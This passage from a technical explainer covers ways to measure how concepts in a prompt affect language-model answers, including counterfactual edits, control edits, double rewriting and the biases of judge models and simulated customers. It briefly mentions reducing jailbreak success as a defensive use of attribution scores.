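The answer options also have to match each edit. In the café question, option A is Salma and option B is Ivory. If the two people swap names, the names in the options have to swap too, so that B still refers to the person who was laughing. If they swap volumes, the options stay as they are. These rules determine what the experiment measures. Both edits describe the same scene, in which Salma is loud and Ivory is quiet, and they differ only in the order of the names and the lettering of the options. A model that always picks the loud person still answers B after the name swap, so names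 have no effect. It answers A after the volume swap, so volume has a large effect. If the editor forgot to swap the options after swapping the names, an unbiased model would seem to respond to names.

GPT-4o's categories were too narrow for Matton and colleagues' statistical model, which assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. That assumption helps only if each category has many concepts, but GPT-4o sorted the 134 concepts in the bias questions into 40 categories, about three concepts each, and the 314 medical concepts into 82. Matton and colleagues merged the 40 categories into three: identity, behaviour and context. Merging them makes the assumption stronger, because a person's name and wealth are now in the same category.

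Some concepts on the lists also overlapped. Matton and colleagues checked 15 questions from each set and found that every listed concept matched something in the text. But in two questions from each set, some of the concepts couldn't change independently. For example, the list for one medical question included both the patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit. The symptoms were the reason for the visit, so removing either concept produced nearly the same edit.

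### Why the medical questions used only removal

For the bias questions, Matton and colleagues replaced each concept once and removed it once, which gave 268 edits. For the medical questions they only removed concepts, which gave 314 edits, because they found it hard to interpret the effect of changing a clinical value. In their example, an edit changes a patient's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, from 30% to 35%. If the answer stays the same, the model may not be using the measurement, or the change may be one that shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-4o also suggested alternative values for the medical concepts, but the researchers left them out because they couldn't judge whether the values were plausible without medical expertise.

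One worked example in their instructions shows how easily a replacement can go wrong. In it, a woman taking lithium for bipolar disorder has a positive pregnancy test, and the listed alternative to "woman" is "man". With everything else fixed, the edited question would describe a pregnant man. This is possible but so rare in exam questions that a model might respond to the oddity rather than to the change in gender.

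Removing a concept avoids having to choose a new value, but, as with taking the name off Daniel's CV, it doesn't show the effect of changing one value to another. A doctor who wants to know whether the model handles low blood pressure correctly needs to compare a reading of 88/55 with a normal one, and someone with medical knowledge would have to choose the values.

### Ways to remove a concept

Removing "short" from the birthday poem prompt is easy because the sentence works without it, but removing the grandmother is harder. If we delete only "for my grandmother", we get "Write a short birthday poem, who loves gardening", which is ungrammatical. If we also delete "who loves gardening", the edit removes two concepts instead of one.

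Matton and colleagues count a concept as removed if nobody should be able to determine its value from the edited text, and the editor can choose how to achieve this. In one worked example, the concept is the gender of two men. The edit changes "man" to "person" throughout, including in the answer options, and "help him get clean" to "help the other person get clean". In the lithium example, the concept is the result of the pregnancy test. The edit deletes the whole sentence about the test, as well as the words "through pregnancy" in one of the answer options.

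The second example removes all mention of the woman's pregnancy test, not only the result. If the edit kept "A urine pregnancy test is performed" and left out the result, a reader would wonder why it was missing. The edit also rewords one of the answer options, which may be part of the reason if the model then chooses differently.

A third approach replaces the original word with a neutral one. ConceptX, Amara and colleagues' method, does this word by word. It treats each content word in the prompt as a concept and ignores words like "the" and "for". In the birthday prompt, "grandmother", "loves" and "gardening" would each count as a concept. ConceptX finds candidates with a program that labels parts of speech, then ranks them by how many links they have in ConceptNet, a large database of words and the relations between them. GPT-4o mini then generates a neutral replacement for each concept,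 perhaps "relative" for "grandmother".

Replacing one word at a time keeps the sentence intact but can leave the concept in place. Changing "a man and his son" to "a person and his son" still reveals the gender through "his". Matton and colleagues' definition would require "a person and their son". Replacements can also be only partly neutral. For example, replacing "grandmother" with "relative" removes her gender and age but keeps the family tie.

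Amara and colleagues acknowledge that there's no clear definition of a neutral word, so they also offer a version that uses antonyms from a dictionary, which anyone can reproduce without a language model. But changing "loves gardening" to "hates gardening" replaces an attitude with its opposite instead of removing it. Many words, such as "gardening", also have no obvious antonym.

ConceptX also differs from a single edit in how it scores a concept. It creates many versions of the prompt, each of which keeps a random set of concepts $S$ and takes out the others. Let $r(S)$ be the target model's response to that version, $t$ a text to compare it with, and $e$ a function that gives a text's embedding. The value of the set is the similarity between the response and $t$:

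$$v(S) = \cos\big(e(r(S)),\, e(t)\big)$$

The importance of a concept $c$ is the average value of the sampled sets that contain it, minus the average value of those that don't:

$$\varphi(c) = \text{mean}_{S \ni c}\; v(S) \;-\; \text{mean}_{S \not\ni c}\; v(S)$$

If $t$ is the model's original response, $\varphi(c)$ measures how much the concept helps to reproduce it. Researchers can also set $t$ to a single word such as "woman" to see which parts of a prompt push the response towards that idea. Because the other concepts vary across versions, $\varphi(c)$ resembles the main effect in a factorial design more than the effect of one edit to one prompt.

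Amara and colleagues compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP, which scores every word or word fragment by leaving it out. They kept the highest-scoring words in each prompt, replaced the rest with ellipses, and checked how close the new response was to the original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP on all three models tested. They also used ConceptX's scores to decide which words to change. These changes shifted the sentiment of responses by 0.252, compared with 0.131 for changing random words. The same approach cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 46% to 24%. Simpler defences, such as adding safety instructions to the prompt, sometimes worked better.

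These results support ConceptX as a way to find influential words. They are much weaker evidence that neutral replacement is better than deletion, because ConceptX also differs from TokenSHAP in scoring only content words. Amara and colleagues justify the ellipses in their test by citing earlier work that found no significant difference between deleting words, replacing them with a default token and replacing them with random ones. The best argument for neutral replacement is still that it avoids the broken grammar deletion can cause.

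### People, templates and editor models

Templates give the most control over what changes. The experimenter writes a fixed text with one or more gaps, and a program fills them in. Amara and colleagues built a set of 240 instructions this way to study gender bias, by adding "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to the end of neutral requests. The two versions of a request differ by a single word and take almost no effort to produce. Most of the hiring experiments described earlier also use templates.

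Template sentences can be unnatural or mean something the experimenter didn't intend. In a message to an AI model, "you" normally refers to the model, so "You are a woman" could work as an instruction to play a female character, while "I am a woman" would tell the model about the user. These are different concepts, and a model could respond to one and not the other.

Templates also work only when the concept appears in a few predictable places, as a name or an age usually does. A template wouldn't work for the anger in a letter of complaint, because the anger comes from word choice, sentence length and what the writer decides to mention, so changing it means rewriting most of the letter.

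A person can write the edits, as people did for the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, and can notice when a change makes the rest of the text absurd. The main drawback is time. At five minutes per edit, the 314 medical removals would take about 26 hours, and the 2,500 word-count edits would take more than 200 hours. Ideally, doctors would edit the medical questions.

An editor model can rewrite freely at a fraction of that cost. Editing was a small part of the work in Matton and colleagues' medical experiment. They used only 314 edits but collected 17,200 answers per target model, 50 for each of the 344 original and edited questions. They also had to write new instructions and worked examples for each dataset, which takes some trial and error. The bigger drawback is reduced control, because the editor produces the whole text again and can alter any part of it. A person could read all 314 edits,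 which is much quicker than writing them.

The approaches can also be combined. An editor model can suggest the concepts and their values, a person can turn the prompt into "Write a short birthday poem for my [relative], who loves [hobby]", and a program can fill in the blanks. Five relatives and four hobbies make 20 prompts that are otherwise identical. The person still has to choose the relatives carefully, because replacing "grandmother" with "nephew" changes both gender and generation.

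## Checking an edit and correcting for unintended changes

After an editor model rewrites a prompt, researchers need to check whether it made the requested change and nothing else. Checking edits one at a time catches faulty ones but tends to miss changes the editor makes in nearly every edit, such as tidying the punctuation. Researchers therefore also use two methods that work on averages. Control edits show how much rewording alone changes the target model's responses, and double rewriting is meant to cancel out the changes the editor makes routinely.

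### What to check

Matton and colleagues read 50 edited questions from each of their two experiments and checked that the question made sense, that the edited concept had changed everywhere it appeared, and that the other concepts had stayed the same. GPT-4o, which wrote the edits, made errors in 6% of the social-bias sample and 10% of the medical sample. Because each sample had only 50 edits, the true error rates could plausibly be from 1% to 17% for the social-bias questions and from 3% to 22% for the medical ones.

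Only one of the 100 edited questions made no sense. The editor had removed the ultrasound finding of a mass near the ovary, but the question still asked which type of cell "this adnexal mass" came from.

Incomplete edits are harder to spot. To hide one patient's gender, GPT-4o changed "A 34-year-old man" to "A 34-year-old" but left "he" and "his" elsewhere in the text. The target model could still infer the gender from the pronouns, so an unchanged answer would not show whether gender had an effect.

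Other edits changed too much. In one bias question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the target model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. Swapping only their races would give a White man and a Black woman. GPT-4o swapped the two people entirely, so gender changed along with race, and a different answer could be due to either change. In a medical question, it removed the patient's body mass index along with the vital signs. It also kept a later sentence saying blood pressure had improved to 101/70, so the edit arguably removed both too much and too little.

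Matton and colleagues checked every edit for the questions they discuss in detail, but their dataset averages still include some faulty edits. They expect these to do little harm because they are rare, though the harm also depends on how large the real effects are. Suppose removing a concept changes 2% of answers, but one edit in ten is faulty and half of the faulty edits change the answer. The measured rate is then $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 6.8\%$, more than three times the true rate.

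### Concepts that the rest of the text gives away

An edit can pass all three checks and still not hide the concept. One medical question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks how to treat her in the long term. Removing the statement that she is anorexic had surprisingly little effect on any of the three target models. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer the diagnosis, because the text still says that she calls herself fat and refuses hospital meals. Similarly, removing an applicant's race may do little if the name suggests it.

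They consider replacement safer because a model is less likely to infer race from the name when the prompt says "White". They also plan to edit correlated concepts together, such as race and name. A joint edit hides the information better, but it measures only the combined effect, not how much each concept contributes.

### When the correct answer changes

Some edits change the right answer, or leave the question without one. In another of the medical questions, a sleep study records 12 pauses in breathing and 30 episodes of shallow breathing over seven hours. One answer option is that the patient has more than five such episodes an hour, which is true because 42 in seven hours is six an hour. GPT-4o's edit deleted the counts, so the text no longer supports this option. A model that stops choosing it may be responding correctly to the deletion, whereas we would suspect a fault if the same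 model changed its answer after an edit to the patient's occupation.

Matton and colleagues can use both edits because they measure whether the answer changes, not whether it is correct. An autorater that marks answers needs a new answer key for every edit. Kalibhat and colleagues could use SymPy to compute the answers to their maths problems, but few other tasks have a solver.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) addresses an easier version of the problem. The researchers added typos, stray characters and paraphrases to standard test questions, and accepted a change if it kept the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of test and change, and three experts labelled smaller samples of the riskiest kinds of change. The needed information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Concept edits are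 unlikely to reach such a high rate, because they are meant to change the content. For a medical question, the surest check is to have a doctor answer the edited version from scratch.

Even when the answer key is correct, an apparent mistake by the target model may be the autorater's. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reliable autorater and can't yet separate the target model's weaknesses from the autorater's. For example, if an edit asks for an image of something unusual, the image generator may draw it correctly but the autorater may fail to recognise it.

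### Checks by programs and other models

A person can read a hundred edits but not thousands, so researchers often automate the checks. A program works well when particular words express the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used word lists to confirm that an edit had added or removed a negation ("not", "never") in a product review, after language models had missed real changes in a pilot. The study tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from a model's internal activations, so its results don't show how a model's answers would change. The same checks would still work for prompts.

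For everything the word lists couldn't cover, two judge models compared the texts in random order, without knowing which one was the edit or what it was supposed to change. They accepted 93% of the edits that swapped gender in a biography, 58% of the negation edits, and 41% of the pairs from CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand. Either the human editors often changed more than one thing or the judges were too strict, and the two judges agreed with each other only poorly to moderately. When two models reread the accepted negation edits, they still rated 12% to 22% of them as broken or as having changed a fact, the opinion or its strength. For example, changing "not good" to "bad" removes the negation but makes the criticism harsher.

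Discarding the rejected edits can bias the average effect, because the average then covers only the remaining prompts, which are probably the ones that are easiest to edit cleanly.

Judge models have particular trouble when an edit rewords a lot of text. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether each passage still meant the same. They judged one version with only the planted change and another in which Gemma 4 31B, one of the four judges, had also reworded the surrounding sentences. The planted sentence was identical in both versions, so the judges should have rejected both.

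| Judge model | Approved with only the planted change | Approved after rewording | Approved after rewording, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

DeepSeek approved one passage even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist in the last column, the judge had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency and causal claim. The checklist helped a great deal, but Kaliutau didn't test whether it also makes judges reject sound paraphrases. The only harmless change in the test was an added heading, which GLM wrongly rejected in 8 of 77 cases when using the checklist.

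Automatic checks of concept edits are therefore most reliable for small edits, which a person can easily check without them. A gender swap alters a few words, which a program can list for a person to read. Making a letter of complaint less angry means rewriting most of it, and a judge model could easily miss that the wording of a deadline has changed from "must" to "should". One remedy is to let a person overrule the judge. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), where models rewrite texts in specified ways, a human reviewer sees both versions with the judge's verdict and reasons, and makes the final decision.

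*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several judge models, treats the difference in score between an original text and its rewrite as the sum of the intended change, accidental changes and noise. Checks can't make every edit perfect, but they only need to keep the accidental part small relative to the intended part. This standard is reasonable, but it is hardest to meet when the intended change has a small effect.

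### Control edits

Even an edit that changes only the intended concept has to change some words, and the target model may respond to those words rather than to the concept. A control edit rewords the prompt but leaves every concept as it was. If answers change as often after control edits as after edits to a patient's gender, the gender result may only show that the model is sensitive to wording.

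In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer for 14.9% of them, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed it for 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, well within chance.

This is a standard problem in causal inference. There are many ways to change a patient's gender in a prompt, such as replacing "man" with "woman", changing the pronouns, or adding the line "gender: female". If these versions have different effects, gender has no single effect, and the result of any one edit reflects both gender and the words chosen to express it.

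A fair comparison needs control edits of about the same size. Yang and colleagues measure the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the concept edit changes, then tell a language model to paraphrase the prompt while changing a similar share. They allow 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point, and otherwise take the closest attempt that changes less. For prompt $i$, let $p_i$ be the base prompt, $p_i'$ the concept edit and $p_i''$ the control edit, and let $d$ measure how far apart the model's answers to two prompts are. The test is whether

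$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

is above zero on average. As a simpler control, they also put a fixed, irrelevant sentence in front of the prompt. Sending the same prompt again shows how much of the change is just sampling noise.

With these controls, some published findings look much weaker. MedPerturb reported that gender and writing style affected models' treatment decisions. When Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with control edits, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold. They also repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment and found that for four of the five significant demographic effects, a control edit had a significant effect too.

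The same method found a clear gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from short biographies, so it doesn't remove every effect. Some concept edits also changed the scores of Klein's probes far more than control edits did. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved a probe's score by 1% to 6% of the gap between its two classes. In probes trained on data where gender and occupation were correlated, changing the gender in a biography moved the score for surgeon or nurse by 9% to 42%.

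A concept can affect a model's answers even if editing it changes them no more often than paraphrasing does. Suppose paraphrasing 100 prompts changes the advice for 14 patients, seven towards surgery and seven away from it. Changing men to women also changes the advice for 14, but always away from surgery. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate the direction of each effect, which is how they measured the bias in the biographies.

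Control edits can also be faulty. A paraphrase that turns "may have a fever" into "has a fever" changes a concept as well as the wording. This makes the model look more sensitive to wording than it is and can hide a real effect of gender. A paraphrase that changes as many tokens as a gender swap might also change more important ones, such as the main symptom instead of words like "his". It would be fairer to paraphrase the same sentences that the concept edit changes.

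### How far rewording and formatting move models

Researchers noticed early on that trivial changes to a prompt could have large effects. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that varies only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and reports how much a model's performance varies. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes this and later work, including a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wording of a prompt for Llama 2 70B, a model that is now several generations old.

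Romanou and colleagues tested more recent models. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the tested models lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Target model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
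|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more fragile. Claude lost an average of 2.8 points from the most harmful word-level changes, and only slightly less, 2.4 points, when it was allowed to reason step by step. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the variation is sampling noise.

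The large losses from word-level changes matter for concept edits because editor models tend to correct typos. If the base prompts contain typos and the edited prompts don't, accuracy can rise by several points even if the concept has no effect. Paraphrasing may cause only small losses for a similar reason. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its more standard wording could make questions easier. It is best to use the same editor model for the concept edits and the control edits, so that both are tidied in the same way.

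Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method creates much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to the models. Many tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, or search its reply for an exact string, rather than judge what the answer means. If a new prompt leads the model to write an option's text instead of its letter, a program searching for "B" will mark a correct answer wrong.

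Hua and colleagues tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. With probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model checked the replies against the correct answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the language model.

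This is strong evidence about average accuracy, but the study's own human grading shows more variation in individual answers. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on the hardest science questions that figure was 48%. Gains and losses can cancel in an average, which helps explain why Claude lost only 0.4 points from paraphrasing while 14% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed, although the models and tests also differ. Explaining a single decision with a single edit therefore still requires control edits, however good the autorater is.

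### Double rewriting

Control edits show how much rewording matters but don't remove its effect from the estimate. Reber and colleagues developed RATE to remove this effect by rewriting each text twice. Here, as in their work, each text is a reply that a reward model grades.

Let $y$ be the original reply and $R(y)$ its reward. The label $w$ is 1 if the reply has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite that sets the concept to $w$. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with one rewrite:

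$$\tilde\delta = \begin{cases} R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w=1 \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(y) & \text{if } w=0 \end{cases}$$

The double-rewrite estimate replaces the original with a version that the editor has changed and then changed back:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w=1 \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w=0 \end{cases}$$

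In both cases, averaging over a dataset gives the average effect. The published example uses a concept that shouldn't matter at all, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", with typos that the researchers added on purpose. GPT-4o had instructions to change only the first letter, but it corrected the typos too:

| Version | Opening | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
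|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$, so starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$. The typos caused the two-point drop, and neither rewritten version has any.

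### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a text into the concept $W$, the features $Z$ that the editor never touches, such as the topic, and the features $\xi$ that it might change by accident, such as typos. They then make two assumptions:

1. The accidental features of a rewritten text follow the same distribution whichever way the editor changed the concept. GPT-4o must be just as likely to fix typos when it adds a vowel as when it removes one.
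2. The reward is a sum, $R = R_{W,Z} + R_\xi$, so the accidental features add or subtract the same amount whether or not the concept is present.

Take a review that has the concept and whose original accidental features are $v$. The true effect is $\tau = R_{W,Z}(1,z) - R_{W,Z}(0,z)$. If $\xi'$ stands for the accidental features after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ for those after the second, the expected estimates are

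$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\delta] = \tau + R_\xi(v) - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi')]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = \tau + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi')] = \tau$$

The single-rewrite estimate includes the effect of the editor cleaning up typos in the original. The double-rewrite estimate compares two texts written by the same editor, so the effect of this cleanup is the same on average in both and cancels out.

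The unintended changes cancel only on average, so the estimate for one text can still be wrong. Another review in the experiment begins "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". GPT-4o changed the opening to "An ex-girlfriend", then back to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites imply a break-up that the original doesn't mention, so it should drop out when they are compared. The reward was −5.2 for the original, −5.2 for the first rewrite and −5.1 for the second, which makes the single-rewrite estimate 0 and the double-rewrite estimate −0.1. Double rewriting is better suited to estimating average effects than to explaining one decision.

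### Tests of double rewriting

In the full vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and gradually raised the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, both the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of existing reviews showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They also measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier, which should be close to zero. They started with roughly 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were unrelated, then changed the set in steps until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the correlation grew, plain comparison gave larger and larger effects. The single-rewrite estimate stayed much closer to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

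The true effect in both tests is about zero, so a method that always returned zero would pass them. In a third test, where the expected effect was positive, Reber and colleagues estimated how much helpfulness raised a reward model's scores while they made the helpful replies in the dataset increasingly complex. The double-rewrite estimate was positive and more stable than the single-rewrite one, but the true size of the effect is unknown, so the test can't show whether the estimate was accurate.

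Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about \$60, or a quarter of a cent per review. Rewriting twice requires twice as many calls to the editing model as rewriting once, but no extra calls to the model under study, which scores two versions of each text either way.

### Where double rewriting fails

Rewriting a message twice doesn't cancel errors that depend on the direction of the edit. Suppose an editor adds emojis when it makes a message friendlier, but not when it makes one angrier. Only the friendly version then has emojis. If the emojis raise the score by half a point, the estimated effect of friendliness is half a point too high. Edits to length have a similar problem, because an editor often adds facts to lengthen a reply and cuts them to shorten it.

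Errors that build up across rewrites can also bias the double-rewrite estimate. If every rewrite makes a text 10% longer, a 100-word original becomes 110 words after one rewrite and 121 after two. The estimate compares the 121-word text with the 110-word one, so it still mixes the effect of length with the effect of the concept. The proof rules this out by assuming that the accidental features of both rewrites come from the same distribution. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as conditions for the method to work, and don't claim that real editors always meet them.

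Some texts have no clear original value of the concept for a second rewrite to restore. Reber and colleagues' sentiment data include a reply, labeled negative, that begins "One great example of a seafood soup is the bouillabaisse". GPT-4o made it more positive, then turned it negative by calling the soup "a disappointing example". The rewards for the original and the two rewrites were 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051, so the single-rewrite estimate is 0.002 and the double-rewrite estimate is about 0.05. The larger estimate comes from comparing praise with criticism that was not in the original. The researchers look for such cases by reading samples, and use only datasets where the concept is consistently well defined.

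### Using it on prompts

None of these experiments edits a prompt to see how a language model's answer changes, and it isn't clear that anyone has tested double rewriting that way. Moving from replies to prompts is a smaller step than it might seem, because a reply is part of a reward model's input just as a prompt is a chatbot's input, but several things could still go wrong.

A language model asked to edit a prompt may obey it instead. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o often answered replies phrased as questions, and they had to tell it explicitly not to. In one case, the original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit", and both rewrites explained the service instead. The reward was 0.077 for the original, 0.108 for the first rewrite and 0.094 for the second. Double rewriting reduced the estimated effect from 0.031 to 0.014 because both rewrites contained the explanation,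 but neither still asked for clarification. This could happen far more often with prompts than with replies, since most prompts are questions or instructions.

The second rewrite also has to restore exact details. If an edit removes the age from "my 90-year-old grandmother", an editor that sees only the edited prompt can't recover it. Giving the editor the original value works for a single fact, but not for the tone of a long letter. In maths problems and code, each rewrite can also introduce errors. If 10% of rewrites fail independently, both rewrites succeed in only 81% of pairs.

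The assumption that rewards are additive is also less plausible for an autorater that gives only 0 or 1. Suppose a model answers correctly if the prompt either has no typos or includes a worked example. Adding the example helps when the prompt has typos, but after two rewrites neither version has any, so the estimated effect is zero. This estimate is correct for prompts without typos but wrong for real user prompts that have them.

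Researchers could test how serious these problems are by repeating the vowel experiment on prompts. They would add typos only to base prompts that start with a vowel, rewrite each prompt twice, and check whether the estimated effect of the vowel on the target model's accuracy stays near zero. Testing a concept with a known, non-zero effect would show whether the method also preserves real effects.

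## When the model infers more than the edit says

Suppose two prompts differ only in the price of a pack of Coca-Cola, \$8 in one and \$14 in the other. A model playing a shopper may infer from the \$14 price that the shop is expensive and its other drinks cost more too. Control edits and double rewriting can't correct for such inferences, because they deal with unintended changes in the text, and here there are none.

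### Changing only a price

Companies and social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate people, for instance to estimate how many customers a price rise would drive away. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, compared simulated customers with real ones. They chose 40 supermarket products, such as instant noodles and batteries, and gave each 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer and asked 50 times whether it would buy the product. They also surveyed 1,000 Americans, who each saw all 40 products at random prices.

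The Americans were less willing to buy as prices rose. GPT-4o mini's demand curve was shaped like an upside-down U, so over part of the range a higher price made the model more likely to buy. Leaving out the price of zero, which is probably rare in the model's training data, didn't change the shape.

Gui and Toubia then had the model fill in details that the prompt left open. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. These may well go together in real shopping data, but changing one price label in a shop wouldn't affect any of them. The evidence is indirect, since a model that gives the competing brand's price when asked may not have used that price when deciding whether to buy.

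A simple equation shows how such assumptions distort the result. Let $D$ be the price, $U$ everything the prompt leaves unstated, and $Y = \beta D + U$ the tendency to buy, so that $\beta$ is the true effect of price. A model that reproduces the patterns in ordinary shopping data will show an effect of

$$b = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U,D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

The second term is how much $U$ tends to change for each extra dollar. Suppose an extra dollar by itself lowers the chance of buying by 10 percentage points, but the model also infers that the rival brand costs 80 cents more. If each extra dollar on the rival's price raises the chance of buying by 8 points, the apparent effect is $-10 + 0.8 \times 8 = -3.6$ points.

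### Two questions in one prompt

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. "The product is priced at \$14. Do you buy it?" could mean either of two things:

- What would the customer do if someone set the price to \$14? The answer is $P(Y \mid do(D))$.
- What do customers do when the price happens to be \$14? The answer is $P(Y \mid D)$.

Call these questions $q_1$ and $q_2$, with correct answers $a_1 \neq a_2$, and let $s$ be the rule that turns a question into a prompt. The rule is ambiguous if $s(q_1) = s(q_2) = p$. However capable a model $f$ is, it sees only $p$, so its answer $f(p)$ can equal at most one of $a_1$ and $a_2$.

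The proof doesn't establish which question a model will answer. Gui and Toubia think it plausible that models tend to answer the second, because they learn mainly from text about a world where nobody randomises prices, and the details the models fill in fit that explanation. A future model could read every such prompt as an experiment, in which case it would answer the first question correctly but get the second wrong.

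Adding detail to a prompt can make it less clear which detail the experimenter is varying. If a prompt describes a health-conscious customer, the sugar in a can, a soda tax and a price, the experimenter might be varying any of the four.

### Finding out what the model assumed

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) turn the fill-in-the-blank idea into a test. They created simulated survey respondents from an age and a sex, then showed each one a statement that favored one of two answers to a political question. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked about the respondent's race, citizenship and party. Reading a statement can't change a person's race, so if the answers differ depending on which statement was shown, the model is simulating different people.

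They measure the difference with the total variation distance, where $A$ is the version of the statement and $z$ runs over the possible answers:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \big|P(z \mid A=1) - P(z \mid A=0)\big|$$

If 60% of answers name one of two parties after the first statement and 40% do after the second, the distance is 0.2. Even if nothing had shifted, sampling noise would produce an average distance of about 0.10 for an evenly split yes-or-no trait with the study's 30 answers per condition. With the five answers per condition from Gemini 3 Flash, the average would be about 0.25.

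Lin, Yun and colleagues found substantial shifts in most of the models they tested, including Gemma 4 31B. The same check would suit concept edits, though its results depend on asking about the right traits.

Another way is to look inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a tool that translates a model's internal activations into text. They used it on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that had answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the model still replied in Russian after they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The translations suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker before it reached that word. The tool can invent details, but here it led the researchers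 to a likely cause, faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

### Stating the other facts

One partial remedy is to state whatever the model might otherwise infer. Gui and Toubia gave GPT-4o mini 500 invented customers for each product, with details such as age, income and family size. This improved the demand curve but didn't fully correct it.

They then fixed the price of a competing drink at \$8.26, Coca-Cola's regular price. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost \$8.26 or less and refused whenever it cost more. Mentioning the competing price in the prompt made it decisive, even though not all real shoppers check it. Psychologists call this kind of undue attention focalism.

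In a further test, Gui and Toubia described real survey participants to the model and added facts about them in stages. The average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates was 0.225 with 14 demographic facts. It fell to 0.097 after they added a score for how easily the person spends money, then rose to 0.203 as they added ten more facts, such as attitudes to risk and the environment. They suggest focalism as the reason. Since they tried only one order, it's hard to tell whether the gap widened because of the number of facts or because of those particular facts.

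The relevance of the added facts seems to matter more than their number. In the survey experiment by Lin, Yun and colleagues, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the simulated respondents in several models differ more between conditions. Adding religious habits and answers to questions about the topic made them more alike. The researchers drew each added fact at random from answers given under both statements, then used it in both conditions. The measured effect of the statements changed over the early rounds and then settled, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the main distortions had gone. The method was less reliable in conversations about books and films, and GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved.

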